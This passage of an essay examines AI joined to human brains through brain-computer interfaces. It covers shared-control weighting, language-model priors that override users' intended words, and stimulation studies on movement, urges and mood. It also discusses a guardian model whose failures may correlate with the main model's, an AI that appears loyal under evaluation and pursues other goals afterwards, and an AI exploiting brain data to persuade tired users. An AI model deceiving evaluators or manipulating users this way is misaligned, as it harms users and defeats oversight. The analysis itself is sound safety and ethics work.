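A read-only link removes direct stimulation and, as niplav accepts, most of the danger that comes with it. But the AI could still influence people through what it shows them, and brain data would let it see which attempts were working. Donoso imagines AI models that detect stress, fatigue or curiosity in a user's brain and adjust the length, complexity and tone of their answers. This might help a tired reader, but an AI could use the same method to find which wording overcomes a customer's hesitation, without the customer saying a word. If Ines had worn a read-only headset, the AI couldn't have rewarded her directly for accepting extra jobs, but it could have offered each one when she was too tired to refuse.

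Some consumer devices are already designed to both read and influence the brain. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) mention two sleep headbands, from the companies Earable and Elemind, that monitor EEG and play sounds intended to alter brain activity. The sounds are a weak form of write access that a ban on electrical stimulation wouldn't cover. The paper also describes an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself, and said that part had been taken from her when surgeons removed the device after the company collapsed.

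A stricter limit would separate the people whose brains developers record from the people who use the AI. Volunteers could wear sensors while rating answers, and everyone else would use the finished model through an ordinary screen. Most of Long's proposals could work this way. The model would have no live data from its users' brains, so it couldn't adjust its persuasion to their unspoken reactions. It might still have learned a lot from the volunteers about how people react.

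### Legal duties for AI that reads the brain

Bhattacharjee and colleagues would make any AI that reads its user's brain a fiduciary. The law treats doctors, lawyers and trustees as fiduciaries, who must put someone else's interests first because that person can't easily check their work. Users of brain-computer interfaces are in a similar position because they can't see how the software interprets their brain signals, and the software may act within milliseconds.

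The July 2025 proposal sets out duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty means never putting profit or a third party above the user, and disclosing any fact that might affect the service. Care covers thorough testing, continued monitoring and support for the user's own decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with informed consent.

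Inside the device, a separate guardian model would check each action the main model proposed. Suppose a paralysed woman uses a BCI to control a robotic arm, and the software detects her brain preparing to reach before she is aware of any intention. The guardian would let the software make the arm more responsive but not start the movement until she consciously intended it. Outside the device, independent review boards would audit the system, and regulators and courts would enforce the duties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues draft an amendment to privacy law that would make any business handling neural data a "Fiduciary Data Controller". They also suggest that companies set up internal committees to review products, and that independent trusts hold the data.

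The amendment binds the business, so it is well suited to harms that a business chooses, such as selling brain data to advertisers. Losing a lawsuit can lead a company to change its behaviour, but there is no obvious reason it would change the behaviour of an AI whose goals nobody knows. The duty of care would at least oblige the company to look for signs that the AI has bad aims, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to appear loyal during evaluation and pursue other goals afterwards.

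The guardian has the same weakness, since it is also a trained model. If the main model proposes a harmful action once in every 1,000 and the guardian misses one harmful action in 100, then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

of all actions are harmful and get through. That holds only if the two models fail independently. If they learned from similar data and have the same blind spots, the guardian could miss nearly everything the main model gets wrong, and the rate would stay close to 1 in 1,000. A guardian could also be too strict and stop people from sharing their own data with researchers they trust. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would rather it warned users, or paused if they seemed confused, than overruled them.

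Some of the other proposed safeguards depend much less on the AI's goals. Engineers could confine the software to a sealed part of the computer, restrict what each chip can send to the others, and prove mathematically that no program can export raw brain recordings. If they did this correctly, the limits would hold even against an unaligned AI. The protection would be narrow, though, because proving that recordings never leave the device doesn't show that the advice on the user's screen is honest.

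## Which part decides what a joined system does

Even a link that only reads the brain needs software to turn brain activity into action. When a paralysed woman tries to pick up a cup with a robotic arm, one program has to detect what she intends, and another may help steer the arm. If the software contributes enough, the arm can do something she never intended, even though nothing has interfered with her brain.

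### Blending two commands

A simple shared controller with an arbitration weight of w produces (1 − w) × the human command + w × the AI command. Suppose the woman wants the arm to move right, towards her cup, but the AI wrongly infers that she wants the plate on her left. Let full speed to the right be +1 and full speed to the left be −1.

| Arbitration weight | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
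| 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 − 0.7 | −0.4 |

At 0.3 the arm moves towards the cup at less than half speed, and at 0.5 it stays still. At 0.7 it moves towards the plate, no matter how clearly she means the cup.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that blending a safe human command with a safe machine command can produce an unsafe path. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the AI steers right, averaging their commands sends the wheelchair into the pillar. The formula also doesn't specify w. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) calls choosing this weight the hard part, because the best value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and the robot's uncertainty.

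Designers give the AI a high weight mainly because brain signals are noisy. Let N be the average squared error in the decoded brain command, and E the average squared error in the AI's guess at what the person wants. If the two errors are independent and neither leans in a particular direction, the most accurate blend has

w = N/(N + E).

With N at 4 and E at 1, the best weight on the AI is 0.8, so the user gives up most of the control. The blend gets closer to what she wants, with an average squared error of 0.8, compared with 4 for the brain signal alone and 1 for the AI alone.

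This is a good reason to raise w as long as the AI's guesses scatter around the right target. If the AI is heading for the wrong object, its errors don't average out, and a weight of 0.8 then turns a wish of +1 into a movement of −0.6.

Some designs try to let the user overrule the AI. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) gives the AI more weight as it becomes more confident, but caps the weight at 0.8 so that the user always has some control. That may not be enough, since at the cap the woman would have to command the arm more than four times as strongly as the AI to move it towards her cup. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a rule that shifts control to the user when their commands diverge from the AI's, when the AI is uncertain, or when the user pushes hard.

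### Experiments with assisted control

Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, tested blending with two people with tetraplegia who had electrodes implanted in their brains. The participants used a robotic arm to grasp blocks or a ball and move them to a raised surface. A camera located the objects, and software inferred which one the person was reaching for. The AI's share of control rose as the hand approached a likely grasp. The user always kept a minimum share, which the researchers could adjust, and got a larger share if their command strongly conflicted with the AI's plan.

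Without assistance, neither participant completed the task in any of 15 attempts. With assistance, the first participant completed it in 13 of 15, and the second grasped the object in 13 of 15 and completed the task in eight of those. Nobody told the participants which mode was running, but their average difficulty ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 8.8 to 2.4 for the first and from 7.8 to 3.2 for the second.

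The software sometimes helped by overruling the user. It ignored commands to close the hand until the hand was in position, and it kept squeezing an object until it received a strong signal to let go. Under direct control, the first participant had often dropped things and the second had never managed to grasp anything, so they presumably had little reason to object.

In September 2025, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported similar gains without surgery in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes tests with four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps, and an AI "copilot" with a camera helped carry out the commands decoded from their brain signals. In separate tasks, they moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each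 for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions.

All four participants were significantly faster with the AI copilot. According to the publisher's media release, carried in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the paralysed participant's performance improved almost fourfold. He moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete that task without it.

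Neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández called the study a preliminary proof of concept in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). It included only one patient, and its tasks were not meant to simulate daily life. He also thought the copilot helped without taking control away from the user. That description is fair when the copilot has identified the right target, but UCLA's account includes no trial in which it pursued the wrong one.

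### When the AI pursues the wrong goal

Muelling and colleagues came across this problem by accident. In a further test, an experimenter named one of two blocks and the second participant had to pick it up. The participant succeeded in 32 of 36 attempts, and one of the four failures happened because the software inferred the wrong block. One such error in 36 attempts is encouraging, but the software had only two blocks to choose between.

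In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) had eleven people use a keyboard to steer a simulated robotic arm, sometimes towards a goal deliberately left off the robot's list of possible goals. With a standard form of assistance, the robot picked a listed goal near the user's path and pulled the arm towards it, so the user had to fight the controls. In a pouring task, the robot sometimes moved the arm smoothly and efficiently to the wrong place and prevented the user from pouring.

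Zurek and colleagues also showed why an AI can be most confident when it is most wrong. Suppose the robot knows two goals. The user's movements would have a probability of 0.001 if she wanted the first and 0.00001 if she wanted the second. Both explain her behaviour very badly, but the robot assumes that one of them must be right, so it gives the first a probability of

0.001/(0.001 + 0.00001) ≈ 99%.

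A controller that sets its weight by this figure will take almost complete control. In the researchers' demonstration, the probability the robot assigned to a wrong goal quickly rose to 1, which would have cut the user's share of control to zero.

Their alternative checks how well the best available goal explains the user's movements, as well as whether it explains them better than the other goals do. If no goal explains them well, the user gets full control. On tasks the robot didn't know, this reduced errors and effort compared with the standard assistance. After a few demonstrations, the robot could also learn the new goal and help with it.

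The method might work less well with a brain-computer interface. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy user pursuing a familiar goal could look like someone doing something new. Brain signals are noisy, so the device would often have to guess whether an odd command was a disagreement or a decoding error. A wrong guess would either override someone who had changed their mind or withdraw help from the people who need it most.

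Such systems can have serious trouble when a user changes their mind. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), simulated users moved towards one coffee cup and then decided they wanted another. With one version of the controller, the longer they had headed for the first cup, the harder it was to steer away from it, because the robot had stopped treating their input as a choice between cups. A change in training largely fixed this. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) illustrates a deadlock in which a robot whose possible goals included only a notepad and some tape resisted a user who was trying to open a drawer.

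Designers built these robots to work out a person's goal and assist with it. The robots had no goals of their own involving the notepad or the first cup, so better inference and a better rule for handing back control would fix most of these failures. These experiments did not include an AI with goals of its own, which would be a harder case because it might benefit from keeping a high weight.

### How a decoder can overrule its user

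Many brain-computer interfaces have no separate AI command to blend with the person's. The software affects the result earlier, when it decides what the person meant. A decoder can do this by combining its prior with the evidence in the signal:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × strength of the evidence.

Suppose a nurse asks a man who can't speak whether he would like the window open. A language model trained on ordinary conversation expects "yes" by 9 to 1, while his brain signal favours "no" by 3 to 1. The odds of "yes" to "no" become

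(9 × 1) : (1 × 3) = 9 : 3 = 3 : 1,

which is a 75% probability of "yes". A device that reports the more likely answer will say "yes", and the nurse will open the window although the evidence from his brain pointed the other way.

The device's answer is reasonable if people in his position say "yes" nine times out of ten, because it will then be right three times out of four when it sees a signal like this. But suppose this man dislikes draughts and refuses as often as he agrees. The same signal then means "no" three times out of four, and the device misreports him each time it does. He could overcome the prior by repeating himself, but two independent signals of the same strength would only make the odds even. A third would favour "no" by 3 to 1.

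The language model has no preference about the window, and nobody designed it to contradict him. A system can override a person's intention without a goal of its own. Making the AI component less ambitious or more obedient wouldn't prevent this kind of error, because the software would be following what it had identified as his answer.

### Speech implants and language models

Implants that restore speech depend heavily on priors. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, published in 2023, describes an implant that decoded the attempted speech of a participant with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. It decoded 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of words wrong from a vocabulary of 125,000 and 9.1% wrong from a vocabulary of 50. In a similar device, described in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, software converts activity from four electrode arrays into a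 phoneme, one of the basic sounds of a language, every 80 milliseconds. A series of language models then turns the phonemes into words, which appear on a screen as the person tries to speak. At the end of the sentence, the device reads it aloud in a synthetic version of the person's own voice.

The language models make these devices much more accurate. According to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), one reduced the median error rate of a 2021 device by 35 percentage points. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, gives that device's final error rate as 25.6%, so without the language model it would have got about three words in five wrong. A language model that makes an unusable device usable helps its user say what they intend far more often than it stops them from doing so.

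The same survey includes a study by Card and colleagues (2026) in which one person used an implant independently at home for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time. The user produced 1.96 million words at 56 words a minute. When the user copied set sentences, 99.2% of the words were correct. In conversation, 92% of the output was rated at least mostly correct, including sentences the user had corrected.

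Copying is easier to score than conversation because the researchers know what the person was trying to say. In conversation only the speaker knows, so listeners may not notice a fluent mistake. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that language models in devices that produce a voice can pull the output towards probable text and away from what the person intended. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) predicts particular trouble with names and other unusual strings. A woman who asks for her friend Maeve might hear the device ask for "Dave". Without a language model, the device might have produced nonsense, which would at least have alerted the listener.

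Paradromics, a Texas company, had its first speech implant placed in a patient in June 2026. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes her as a 68-year-old from Michigan with primary lateral sclerosis, a disease that affects the nerve cells controlling movement. Her first freely chosen sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say", and Paradromics reports that the device decoded it exactly as she intended. She also spoke to her grandchildren by telephone. These results show that she can choose her own words, but common sentences like this one are also the easiest for a language model to predict. A more unusual sentence would better test whether the device follows her or the language model's prior.

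Users can check the output if it appears on a screen before anyone acts on it. *Decoding the decoder* recommends showing how uncertain the device is, making corrections quick and giving users a reliable way to turn decoding off. Conduit's imagined auto-send setting would remove the chance to check by passing decoded instructions straight to an AI agent. Corrections also need a separate, dependable channel. If a man can reject a sentence only by thinking "no", and the decoder's prior favors "yes", that prior can distort his correction as well as his original answer.

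Designers could rely less on language models. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) reports meaningful decoding of letters from brain activity without a separate language model to revise the output. That removes one source of bias, although a decoder trained on sentences can still learn which letters usually follow which. Better electrodes would help more directly, because a clear signal can outweigh the language model's prior. If the man's signal had favoured "no" by 90 to 1, the model's 9 to 1 prior would hardly have mattered.

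### Whether users notice

People might be able to protect themselves if they could feel when a device had overruled them. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action oneself the sense of agency. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, list several reasons it might be weaker with a brain-controlled device than with a hand. The device gives no bodily sensation of movement, it is harder to control, and using it is tiring.

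In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, volunteers used brain signals to produce a movement on a screen and then said whether they felt in control of it. When the movement went in the direction they intended, they said yes 84% of the time, but this fell to 58% as the researchers lengthened the delay before the movement appeared. When it went in the wrong direction, they still said yes 20% to 34% of the time.

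Most people therefore noticed most of the reversals, but a reversed movement is about as obvious as an override can be. Users would find it much harder to notice a device replacing one polite phrase with another, or moving an arm to a slightly different spot.

Users can also feel in control when they aren't. *Mine Works Better*, a study of brain control in virtual reality, summarises earlier experiments in which researchers faked some or all of a device's successes. In one, people felt they were causing actions they had no control over. In another, people controlled a humanoid robot, and adding false successes raised the apparent success rate from 80% to 90%. Their average rating for sense of agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. Inflated feedback helped some poor performers improve but made some good performers worse.

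These findings weaken Musk's hope that an AI would be safe because its ideas felt like the person's own. That feeling seems to depend heavily on whether the visible result matches what the person wanted. If an AI usually gave people what they wanted, they would come to feel that its ideas were their own, and could still feel that way when it occasionally did something else.

People seem to care about control for its own sake. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, yet users have preferred to keep more control. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, argue that heavy automation makes users feel less empowered, and built a kitchen robot system with three levels of help. This preference for control could restrain designers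 who would otherwise keep raising w, but less so if a device can satisfy it by making people feel in charge.

### When the AI outgrows the person

In today's devices, the AI component has less information about most things than its user does. Advocates of merging have a much more capable AI in mind. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposals for handling advanced AI, describes an argument by the computer scientist Hugo de Garis that this difference defeats the purpose of merging. He argues that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of the hybrid would be insignificant, and the result would hardly differ from an AI with no person attached.

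Suppose a brain and its artificial partner start with equal processing power, and the partner's power doubles every year. After ten years the brain's share of the total is

1/(1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

According to the survey, the futurist Ray Kurzweil supports connecting brains to computers but accepts a version of this argument. He thinks the connection would let people keep pace with AI for only another couple of decades.

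A component that does little of the processing can still have much of the control, because designers can give it a large arbitration weight. De Garis therefore needs a further reason to think that the person's weight would shrink along with their share of the processing, and the formula for the most accurate blend provides one. If the brain signal keeps an error of 4 while the AI's error in predicting what the person wants falls from 1 to 0.04, the best w rises from 0.8 to 0.99. Engineers who only wanted a more accurate device could thus reduce the person's share of the command to 1% without anyone deciding that people should lose control.

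Human slowness adds to the pressure. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, each carrying only about one bit because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in activities as different as playing video games and competitive memorising. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same rate, and suggest he could use a telephone instead.

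Neuralink's record for cursor control, 11.32 bits a second, is close to that estimate. It is a large gain for someone who can't move, but it suggests that implants may restore ordinary human speed without greatly exceeding it. A supporter could reply that the estimate covers what people deliberately express, and that a device might read many other signals at once. Those signals, such as a flicker of irritation, are not decisions. They could give the AI more information about the person, but they would not make the person decide any faster.

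Suppose a project needs 10 minutes of human decisions and 60 minutes of AI work. If the AI becomes 60 times faster, the total falls from 70 minutes to 11, 10 of which are human decisions. A competitor who removed the person would finish in one minute. niplav argues that in merged systems generally, the AI is the bottleneck at first, but the person becomes the bottleneck once the AI surpasses people at most of the work, partly because someone has to translate the AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones. Merged systems might then lose to AI systems with no human part. This competition would create pressure to remove the person even if the AI had no motive to do so.

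### Chess teams and later evidence

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let entrants combine people and computers however they liked. Grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill in managing the machines. For some years the result encouraged the belief that a person plus a computer would beat a computer alone.

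The human-computer team had an advantage only while the human could see things the computer missed. Chess programs then improved until even a strong player had little to add. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, now generally allows computer help, and almost all top-level games end in draws.

The chess record shows what happens to a person's contribution to finding good moves, but not what happens to their goals, because the rules of chess fix the goal in advance. A player who leaves everything to the program still gets the win they wanted, but someone who leaves everything to an AI component has no guarantee of getting what they want.

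Evidence from other tasks follows a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do worse on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and showed gains on creative tasks, such as writing. Combining the two usually helped when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and usually hurt when the AI was better.

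The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has since become much better at many tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a person will now reduce the score more often. But these scores measure accuracy or quality on a task that researchers set, whereas a person in a merged system is also supposed to stop it from doing the wrong task. A person who slightly lowers performance but prevents a serious accident is probably still worth including.

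*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) compared several ways for clinicians and an AI to share control of a robot that steers instruments through blood vessels, using laboratory models instead of patients. Giving the AI more autonomy did not consistently improve performance or make clinicians more willing to accept the system. Some valued controlling forward movement because it let them slow down or stop before a critical branch. Among the AI-driven modes, clinicians gave the best overall ranking to one in which the AI navigated whole sections of the route, either set in advance or chosen by the clinician.

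### How few bits a goal requires

That preference suggests the best reply to de Garis. A person only has to choose what the AI works on, and can do that without matching its speed or sharing in most of its work. Setting a goal takes far less information than carrying it out. Picking one option from 1,024 takes ten bits, or about a second at Zheng and Meister's rate, and the AI might then spend a month on the chosen project.

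Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this division of labour on a small scale in *NI-ACT*. They used recordings from the motor areas of monkeys' brains, made while the animals reached in different directions, to direct a simulated robotic arm. The software read a short stretch of brain activity once, before the arm moved, and inferred one of seven directions, a choice that carries at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. The robot then used its cameras to find the cube in that direction and pick it up, updating its plan about twice a second without any further brain signal.

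With the best method of passing on the signal, the robot lifted the intended cube in 107 of 132 trials and never lifted a wrong one. Li and colleagues then substituted a recording made while the monkey reached in a different direction. In 16 of these trials, another cube lay in the new direction. The robot lifted that cube in 13 of the 16 and never lifted the original target, so a few bits from the brain had controlled the whole movement. In another test, brain activity from before the monkey moved was enough to complete 20 of 30 grasps.

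No monkey or person was controlling the robot as it moved, so nobody could correct it, and an error in reading the goal would have affected the whole attempt. Li and colleagues also did not compare their method with continuous control. But the results show that a small signal can direct a much larger amount of machine activity, so de Garis's argument from relative size is not decisive.

The robot followed the signal because its training had given it no other way to choose. The researchers had shown it each arrangement of cubes three times, with a different cube as the target each time, so it could not tell from the scene alone which to pick. They also switched off a component that might have let it settle on a target without the brain signal. The AI that Musk wants to join to people would come with general knowledge and learned tendencies, and nobody knows how to remove every influence on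 its choices except its user. An unaligned AI could receive the same few bits without error and still do something else.

The reply also assumes that the AI understands what the bits mean. A message as short as "Look after my mother" works between sisters because they already agree about what looking after her involves. A stranger would need much longer instructions, and an AI that didn't share the background might follow the instruction literally and still neglect the mother. When a person supplies fewer bits, the AI has to fill in more of the goal from what it has already learned.

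Someone also has to draw up the options. Suppose an AI considers a million possible plans and shows its user the best eight. Picking one plan from a million takes about 20 bits of information. The user's choice among eight supplies 3 of them, and the AI's shortlist supplies the other 17. The shortlist saves her a great deal of reading if the AI ranks plans by her wishes. Otherwise, she can choose freely and still end up with a plan that suits the AI. She could reject all eight, but she would need some idea of what the AI had left out to know when she should.

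Finally, those few bits have to be the person's own. An AI that could only read her brain would have to persuade her to choose differently, but one that could also write to it might be able to change the choice as she made it.

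## Whether a signal to the brain can change what a person intends

niplav fears that an AI with write access to a person's brain could change what they intend without persuading them. Doctors have sent electrical signals into human brains for decades, mostly to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, which provides direct evidence of what such signals can do.

Suppose a woman has decided to stay in her chair until a friend calls. A device could make her leg kick while she still means to sit. It could give her an urge to stand up, which she might resist. Or it could make her stop caring about the call and decide, for reasons that seem good to her, to go out. niplav's argument depends on something close to the third effect, because someone whose leg kicks by itself knows that something is wrong.

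### Movements and urges

Before operating on a patient with epilepsy, surgeons often stimulate parts of the brain to find the areas they must avoid. Fried, Katz and colleagues did this with 13 patients in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (1991). They placed electrodes on the inner surfaces of the brain's two halves, mainly to study the supplementary motor area, which is involved in preparing movements. Over several days, they passed small currents between neighbouring electrodes for up to five seconds at a time.

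Stimulating 299 sites produced a response at 129 and a visible movement at 81. Across 15 sites, four patients reported an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen. Across six sites, three patients felt a movement that did not take place. One said, "I feel my arm is moving," while the arm stayed still.

A stronger current sometimes turned an urge into a movement, though not always the movement the patient had felt an urge to make. The movement was often closer to the trunk, and occasionally it involved a different limb. At some other sites, a stronger current produced no movement. An AI using such an electrode could not reliably produce a particular action.

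Urges also seem hard to produce. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 452 stimulations of much the same region in 38 patients. Stimulation caused 141 involuntary movements and slowed or stopped a movement in 30 cases, but in only two cases did a patient feel an urge to move and not move. That is about 0.4% of stimulations, compared with 5% of the sites in the earlier study. The teams used different electrical settings, and Fried and colleagues also counted feelings of anticipation, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

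In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) came closer to producing an intention in seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left side made them want to move their lips or talk. With more current, they believed they had moved, although sensors detected no activity in their muscles. Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* quotes a 76-year-old man who had "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth". When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their mouths or limbs but firmly denied having moved.

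People can evidently believe they have moved when they haven't, or move without realizing it. The impulse to move also seems to feel different depending on which brain area is stimulated. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts the feeling of "wanting to move" that comes from stimulating the parietal cortex with the uncontrollable urge that comes from stimulating the supplementary motor area. People are more likely to resist an urge that feels foreign than a wish that feels like their own, so the parietal result supports niplav's view more than the supplementary motor result does.

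This evidence has limits. *Free will debates* points out that the researchers did not test whether patients could tell a stimulated intention from one of their own. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that in one patient, a tumour near the stimulated site might have reorganised the surrounding cortex. The intentions were also all about simple movements, not long-term plans.

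### Mood and motivation

Deep brain stimulation lasts much longer. A surgeon implants thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest, which can run day and night for years. In Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Parts of the nucleus are also involved in emotion and thinking, and current meant to relieve a tremor can spread into them.

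*Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of patients with Parkinson's disease or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the first months, some patients became euphoric, impulsive or hypomanic (unusually energetic and elated, but without full mania). These effects were more likely when the current reached the inner part of the nucleus, and they usually passed. Later, apathy and depression were the greater concern. In one group, 3% of patients had apathy before surgery and 25% had it about six years afterwards. Another team found that patients' emotional state was stable at five and eight years.

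Lellis, Menacho Herbas and da Silva (2024), in *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, found that depression was the most frequent psychiatric disorder after the operation. Only two of the 11 studies they reviewed reported mania on its own. Estimates of the prevalence of apathy after surgery range from 21% to 78%, according to the trial plan *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study*.

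*Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus in Parkinson's Disease* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) combined nine studies and found that apathy scores rose by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of patients would be more apathetic after surgery than the average patient was before it, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. This modest average shift could include large changes in a few people.

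The electrode may not be responsible for all of it. Doctors usually reduce a patient's dopamine drugs after the operation, which can itself cause apathy, and the disease keeps advancing. If the effects simply add up,

change since surgery = effect of stimulation + effect of less medication + effect of the disease.

*Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which the rise in apathy did not depend on the reduction in drugs. Pomes and colleagues think that reducing the drugs too fast is a major factor, although studies have produced conflicting results on whether larger reductions lead to worse outcomes. They found no randomised trial mainly about psychiatric effects in their review.

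Medication complicates the evidence on impulsivity too, but in the opposite direction. In most of the studies reviewed in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020), fewer patients had impulse-control disorders after surgery than before. Dopamine drugs can cause these disorders, so lower doses after surgery may explain the improvement. Researchers can separate the effects of stimulation from those of medication by testing the same patients with the stimulator on and off while their medication stays the same. The results of these tests are mixed. In one experiment, patients took fewer risks in a gambling task with the stimulator on. This method cannot detect effects that take months to appear.

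### Patients who welcomed the change

In some individual cases, switching the device off and on makes the cause much clearer. A Dutch report on manipulating mental competence (Leentjens et al., 2004) described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. With the stimulator on, he could move fairly well but was manic and had run up serious debts, and medication did not control the mania. With it off, he was mentally well but so disabled that he would have needed to live in a nursing home. His doctors judged him competent while it was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

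This man's choice passes an unusually strict test of whether it reflected his earlier values, because he had already experienced mania and made the decision with the device off. But he accepted mania so that he could move, which is different from approving of the debts. Any satisfaction he felt while manic would have been poor evidence that he was well.

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) reported a happier case in *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens*. Surgeons had placed electrodes in a 59-year-old man's nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat his OCD. He had previously listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. After the operation he became devoted to Johnny Cash, bought his CDs and DVDs, and listened to little else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

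He was pleased with his new taste, so the change passes the test of present values. It probably passes the test of earlier values too, because few people would refuse treatment for fear of liking a different singer. An electrical signal therefore changed what he liked without causing harmful value drift. The change was very specific, but nobody intended it. His doctors wanted to relieve his OCD and would not have known how to make him prefer a particular singer, such as Elvis.

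Patients can also ask for more of a change than their doctors intended. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a man with OCD and severe anxiety who became intensely happy at a higher stimulation setting. He later asked his doctor to turn the stimulation up a little beyond what his symptoms required, but the doctor controlled the setting and refused. The request was sincere, but he made it after feeling how happy the stimulation could make him.

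It is unclear how often stimulation changes someone's personality. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 patients for *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease*, and 19 described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argue in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* that ethicists have drawn large conclusions from a small number of original studies. Recovery can itself be disorienting. Someone who walks easily again after ten years of illness might well feel like a different person, even if the stimulation affected only movement.

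### Devices that adjust the signal themselves

A conventional brain stimulator delivers the same pulses whatever the brain is doing, while a closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts the stimulation in response. Since 2013, some people with epilepsy have had closed-loop implants that detect the start of a seizure and deliver pulses intended to interrupt it. In February 2025, the FDA approved a closed-loop stimulator from Medtronic for Parkinson's disease. It responds to a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen when patients are stiff and slow.

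A simple controller of this type follows the rule

new setting = old setting + k × (measured activity − target activity),

where k determines how strongly the device reacts. If the rhythm is stronger than the target, the current goes up, and if it is weaker, the current comes down. Oehrn and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Versus Conventional Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, compared adaptive with ordinary stimulation in four patients who did not know which they were receiving. The adaptive version reduced the time they spent with their most troublesome symptom.

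Scangos and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to mood in *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation in an Individual with Treatment-Resistant Depression*. They first searched one woman's brain for activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and for a place where stimulation relieved them. Her implant delivered a six-second burst of stimulation when it detected that activity, for a total of up to 30 minutes a day. Her depression improved quickly, and the improvement lasted. A study of one patient can't show how well the treatment would work for others, and some of her improvement may have come from her hope that it would work and the attention she received.

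This is already a two-way link that affects how someone feels, and an algorithm controls when it acts. It resembles Ines's link, except that hers rewarded her for accepting jobs. The rule above would work equally well for either purpose, because it doesn't check whether the target is good for the patient. In the real case, doctors chose the target, and the algorithm could not change it.

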